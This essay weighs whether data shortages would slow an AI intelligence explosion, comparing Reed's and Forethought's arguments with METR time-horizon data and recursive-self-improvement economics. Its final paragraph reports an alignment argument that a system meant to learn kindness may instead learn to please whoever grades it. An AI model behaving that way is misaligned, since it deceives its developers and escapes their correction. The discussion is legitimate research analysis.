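Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, defends the same position in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which contrasts his views with Reed's.

According to Forethought, developers may lack data quantity (more data of a kind they already have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (data on missing skills and knowledge). Forethought also divides the future into three phases. First, AI systems come to match humans at AI research. Then, in a "software intelligence explosion", they improve AI software faster and faster while computing hardware stays roughly constant. Finally, AI learns the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

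| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already limits the gains from larger pretraining | Already limits the gains from larger pretraining | May require data on many separate research tasks |
| Software explosion | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve beyond the level of human experts | Human writing doesn't cover newly invented techniques |
| Broad deployment | Not treated separately | Not treated separately | Data on most jobs is missing at first, but an efficient learner needs little |

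Forethought therefore agrees with Reed that data will be a problem but disagrees about how long the problem would last once AI systems were doing the research.

### Practice, and data nobody has collected

Reed supports the premise about practice with evidence of how developers work. Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning, says each one takes an engineer about a week and is meant to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training on one task fixed many others, developers would not have to fix failures one at a time. This is evidence that transfer is limited, but it does not show that transfer is absent, because a week of an engineer's time may be worth paying for even when a skill would eventually have improved without it. Yin and colleagues found considerable transfer between chat and mathematics. Forethought accepts that trained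 networks generalise badly and that gains from reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent.

A system may also need only a little practice. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, and took fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. A system that can do this in an unfamiliar job would still need practice, but it could get that practice after starting work.

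The premise that companies lack the data is partly a guess, as Reed says. He reasons that most writing about a job describes it or gives advice, rather than recording the steps of someone doing it. Code is the main exception, since a program is the work itself. He compares training on text about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The experiments that deleted medical text are firmer support than this analogy, because those models could no longer answer questions about medicine. However, the experiments tested knowledge, and Reed is mostly concerned with practical skill. Forethought also expects AI companies to lack data on most jobs at the end of the software explosion.

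Reed is right that even a learner a thousand times more sample-efficient learns nothing from no data, but this proves only that a model needs some data from a field. Sample efficiency determines how much it needs, and therefore how long the data takes to collect. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras. Each group would produce over 300 years of recorded experience in four months. A learner that needed ten years of experience would have enough in under four days.

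Today's models are nowhere near this. Forethought estimates that they learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If the same ratio applied to learning a job, a model would need at least a million years of recordings instead of ten, which would take those 1,000 people a thousand years. Forethought has evidence that efficient learning is possible, because people do it, but its claim that automated researchers would discover how within months is an extrapolation. Reed notes that much of the past improvement in training efficiency seems to have come from better data rather than better algorithms, and Forethought concedes that this is quite plausible. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, and expects more from learning within a model's context, synthetic data based on a few real examples, and a search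 for new methods.

Recordings are also limited to showing how people do a job now, and a more efficient learner does not remove this limitation. Such recordings may be enough to automate the job, which is what Forethought's last phase requires, but a superintelligence has to outperform the best people at it. That usually requires trying new methods and seeing what happens. Both sides accept that some experiments cannot be rushed. Transformer gives the example of a drug that slows ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

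Companies also have to agree to share their data. Forethought imagines an industry of three firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, but the firm that held out would take $4 of that, leaving the sellers worse off than before. Each firm might wait for the others to sell. Forethought thinks firms will find ways around this, such as exclusive deals in which the AI learns from a company's data but works only for that company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software explosion. But AI companies currently attract business customers by promising not to train on their data.

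### Simulated practice

Reed uses an analogy and evidence from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, to argue that simulations cannot fill the gap. By Reed's account, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automated tests accept. A developer who saw only the test results would overestimate the model's ability, even though programming is one of the easiest fields to check. Building a convincing simulation of running a company is even harder.

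Building better simulations takes people who know the work being simulated. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits how fast his company can produce them, and that anyone who goes too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells these environments, and his evidence is about current methods. He thinks the constraint could change.

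Reed's argument about markets is more speculative, as he acknowledges. He calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. He argues that people reveal their preferences only by choosing, so data on whether they will buy a new product doesn't exist until somebody offers the product for sale. Reed compares an AI system emerging from a data centre to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks preparing, and the other players wreck his plans almost immediately.

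But a human entrepreneur also lacks data on how customers will react to a new product, and an AI system could outperform the entrepreneur just by guessing better. People do have an advantage from their experience with earlier products, and an AI company would need access to records of that experience. So this argument also depends partly on how quickly companies will share their data.

AI research is different because AI companies do it themselves, so they can watch every failure in real use and design training to fix it. This is Forethought's reason for thinking that data would not stop the software explosion. Reed replied in Transformer that AI research includes many skills that take real-world experience, from research judgement to running huge computer clusters and manufacturing chips. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting enough recordings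 would take months, and learning how to use them would take longer. In his view, such delays could add several years.

### Learning algorithms and trained networks

Forethought's central argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess cannot play Go. Forethought also cites the transformer's success beyond text, as Pope did. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people now use it for string theory. The automated researchers would therefore need to produce an algorithm that could learn a job from as little data as a person does, rather than a network that already knew every job. Companies could then apply that algorithm to one job after another.

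The transformer example has the same weakness here as in Pope's argument, because developers had plenty of data of each kind. AlphaZero could also play as many games as its training required. Neither case shows that an algorithm that learns *efficiently* in one field will also do so in a very different one, which is what matters where data is scarce.

Human learning does show this, but applying it to AI is an analogy. Evolution shaped the human brain in the physical world, and people later used it for abstract problems. AI companies would need transfer in the other direction, from digital tasks to physical and social ones. Forethought answers that companies can deliberately aim for learning that transfers and measure whether they have achieved it, whereas evolution was not directed toward that goal.

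Reed's best reply is that the automated researchers could not tell when they had succeeded. To compare two learning algorithms, they would have to test both on a wide range of problems. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre would have problems that represent the real world well enough, and he points out that evolution did have them. An algorithm might do better on coding and mathematics by exploiting something those fields share, such as exact and immediate feedback, and then do badly in a field without it.

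Forethought proposes that researchers develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then test how well it learns quite different ones. These could include the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. The researchers would add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the algorithm until it transferred well to new tasks. Forethought argues that an algorithm that could handle such large differences between digital tasks could probably also handle the move to real work.

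This is a sensible test, but if researchers keep changing the algorithm until it learns accounting software quickly, accounting software becomes one of the tasks they developed it on. They would need to set some fields aside and test the algorithm on them only once, at the end. They would also need to measure how much data the algorithm took to reach a fixed level in each new field, because almost any algorithm will get there with enough data. Most digital tasks are quick and cheap to repeat, unlike a clinical trial or a long negotiation, so the few real-world tasks would provide the evidence most relevant to Reed's objection. Neither side cites results from such a test.

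Self-driving cars are the nearest historical case, and Transformer describes how sceptics use it. Engineers tried to improve the cars through repeated practice, much as AlphaZero improved at chess, but it took decades instead of hours because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The case is good evidence that real-world feedback can be slow, but weaker evidence about a future learner as efficient as a teenager, who needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

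### Leaving human-written material behind

Forethought expects a shortage of good data to slow the software explosion. Developers now improve their data by filtering web text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building training environments out of software that people wrote, all of which draw on skills people already have. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought thinks this will be harder than copying an expert but will still work, because hard problems are often easier to set and check than to solve.

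Another problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", arises when AI systems invent new techniques. Current models learned about the transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, not from the paper that introduced it. Nobody will have written that much about a technique that an AI system invented last week. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on older techniques but fall behind them on techniques that AI systems invent. They could write the missing tutorials and programs themselves, but this would take computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. The studies that relate a model's accuracy to how often a fact appears in its training data support this concern, though they tested facts, not research techniques.

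Forethought argues that neither factor would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose that without them, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one month from there to superintelligence. If they made both steps take 50% longer, the first would last six months and the second one and a half months. The second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

The conclusion depends on the handicap being the same at every step. If data limits made the earlier step 50% longer but the later one six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought argues that the handicap should stay roughly constant because each new technique arrives with no human writing about it. This is a reasonable argument about the lack of writing, but automated researchers may also find it harder to check each other's work as it becomes more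 advanced, which would increase the handicap.

Forethought would be surprised if data limits made the software explosion take more than twice as long. This is the author's judgement, not a calculation, and it applies only to the software explosion. Forethought says that data might also significantly delay the automation of AI research before the explosion starts, so a forecaster who accepts the estimate can't just double the time from today to superintelligence.

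### How strong the feedback is now

All of this assumes that AI can make AI research accelerate in the first place. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close that is. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

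$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The quantity r is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each additional point increases effective research effort, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

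The reasoning follows a loop in which algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, models gain 6.5 points, and the better models must increase research effort at least 2.7-fold for the next round to keep up.

There is very little data on how much a point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points over about the same period, so each point was worth about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is below the threshold, even though a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. At 9% a point, the loop would increase research effort about 1.8-fold instead of 2.7-fold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

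More recent evidence indicates that research at Anthropic is speeding up. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this figure is very uncertain. A faster pace does not by itself meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's computing power and staff may also have grown.

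METR also saw no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or new algorithms would seriously slow progress over the next twelve months. This counts somewhat against Reed, but METR said it had little confidence in the conclusion and had changed its mind several times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the evidence most relevant to data limits.

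The words "well-defined tasks" also matter, because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones appear in their condition. AI research could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities lagged behind for lack of data, which is essentially Reed's prediction in an economic model. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. But a narrow system might also discover a much more efficient learning algorithm, as Forethought expects, and broad capabilities would then catch up.

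Even if AI speeds up algorithmic progress, the acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's cost to a tenth would make the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to zero would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt, and think AI is most likely to help with the parts that take few resources to check.

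Their model also includes a slower loop through the economy, in which companies use better AI, produce more and generate more data for the next models. Reed describes a similar route. Capabilities could accelerate through this loop too, but no faster than companies adopt AI.

### What this does to trend lines

Many forecasts of superintelligence extend the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H is

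$$t = d \log_2 (H/H_0).$$

Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, the time horizon on software tasks would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 13.5 months. But horizons differ greatly between fields. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's would start at about ten minutes and, at the same doubling rate, trail software by about 27 months.

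| Field | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time until a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Horizon 100 times shorter | 10 minutes | 4 months | 40 months |
| Horizon 100 times shorter | 10 minutes | 8 months | 80 months |
| Horizon 100 times shorter | 10 minutes | Depends on data nobody has collected | No date follows |

Reed and Forethought disagree about which of the lower rows applies to most jobs. If a good learning algorithm spreads quickly from field to field, a forecaster can expect the slower fields to follow the software trend after a delay. But if progress in each field depends on that field's own data, the forecaster can't use the software trend to predict when the data will arrive.

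Even the starting point for software is uncertain. METR fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. In January, METR's (2026) suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies near or beyond the end of the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then used. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the recorded task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay the date when horizons reach a working month by only two months. An error in the doubling time matters more, since a doubling every six months would move that date from 13.5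 months away to 20.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report by The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take about seven months to get from 40-hour tasks to ones that take a person a working month.

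Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Reed's view that AI progress lags on tasks without an automatic check. They also give forecasters no trend to extrapolate, because one cannot calculate a doubling time from zero useful evaluations.

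Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's trend is misleading even for work inside AI companies. In OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, the length of real tasks that its models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Real work is a better guide to usefulness than a benchmark, but staff may give a better model harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold down the measured task length even as the model's ability rose.

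### The slowest field and the most dangerous ones

The effect of data limits on a forecast also depends on what one is forecasting. Yudkowsky's standard for superintelligence is beating humanity at all cognitive tasks. If $T_i$ is the date on which AI passes this bar in field i, superintelligence arrives at

$$T_{\text{all}} = \max_i T_i,$$

so the slowest field sets the date. Suppose AI surpasses everyone in software next year, in chemistry in three years and in diplomacy in twenty. By the all-tasks standard, superintelligence is twenty years away. A single field with slow feedback and little data could delay it by decades, even if Reed were wrong about all the others.

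A system can transform the economy or cause a catastrophe without meeting that standard. It needs only the skills required for that outcome, which may all be in fields with plenty of data. In the example, a system that could break into almost any computer might exist next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to produce breakthroughs in mathematics or new materials while messier fields improve slowly. They warn that a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or countries, and that sudden gains would leave less time to build safeguards. A plan that also required building factories or negotiating for years would be limited by the system's skill at those tasks, unless people did them.

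Reed suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how AI companies use their own models internally, since he expects broad superintelligence to come through deployment. His conclusion follows only if broad superintelligence is the main concern. If skill at software and AI research is dangerous in itself, data limits offer little reassurance, because these are the skills that companies can most easily train models in without deploying them.

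In August 2026, some alignment researchers argued that data limits constrain an AI system's abilities less than its values. Almost any environment penalises mistaken beliefs. A system that has learned a bad arithmetic shortcut will find that its accounts don't balance, and it can correct the shortcut without help. But if its developers meant to teach it to be kind and it instead learned to please whoever was grading it, nothing in the physical world will contradict this, and the system has no reason to change unless it already cares what its developers meant. Soares made an earlier version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem*. The argument rests on reasoning and examples, not on an experiment that measured both kinds of generalisation. It is also weaker for skills with slow or unclear feedback, since a system that misjudges a ten-year research programme may not find out for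 ten years. If the argument is right, developers would have the least assurance of controlling the abilities that extend furthest beyond the training data.
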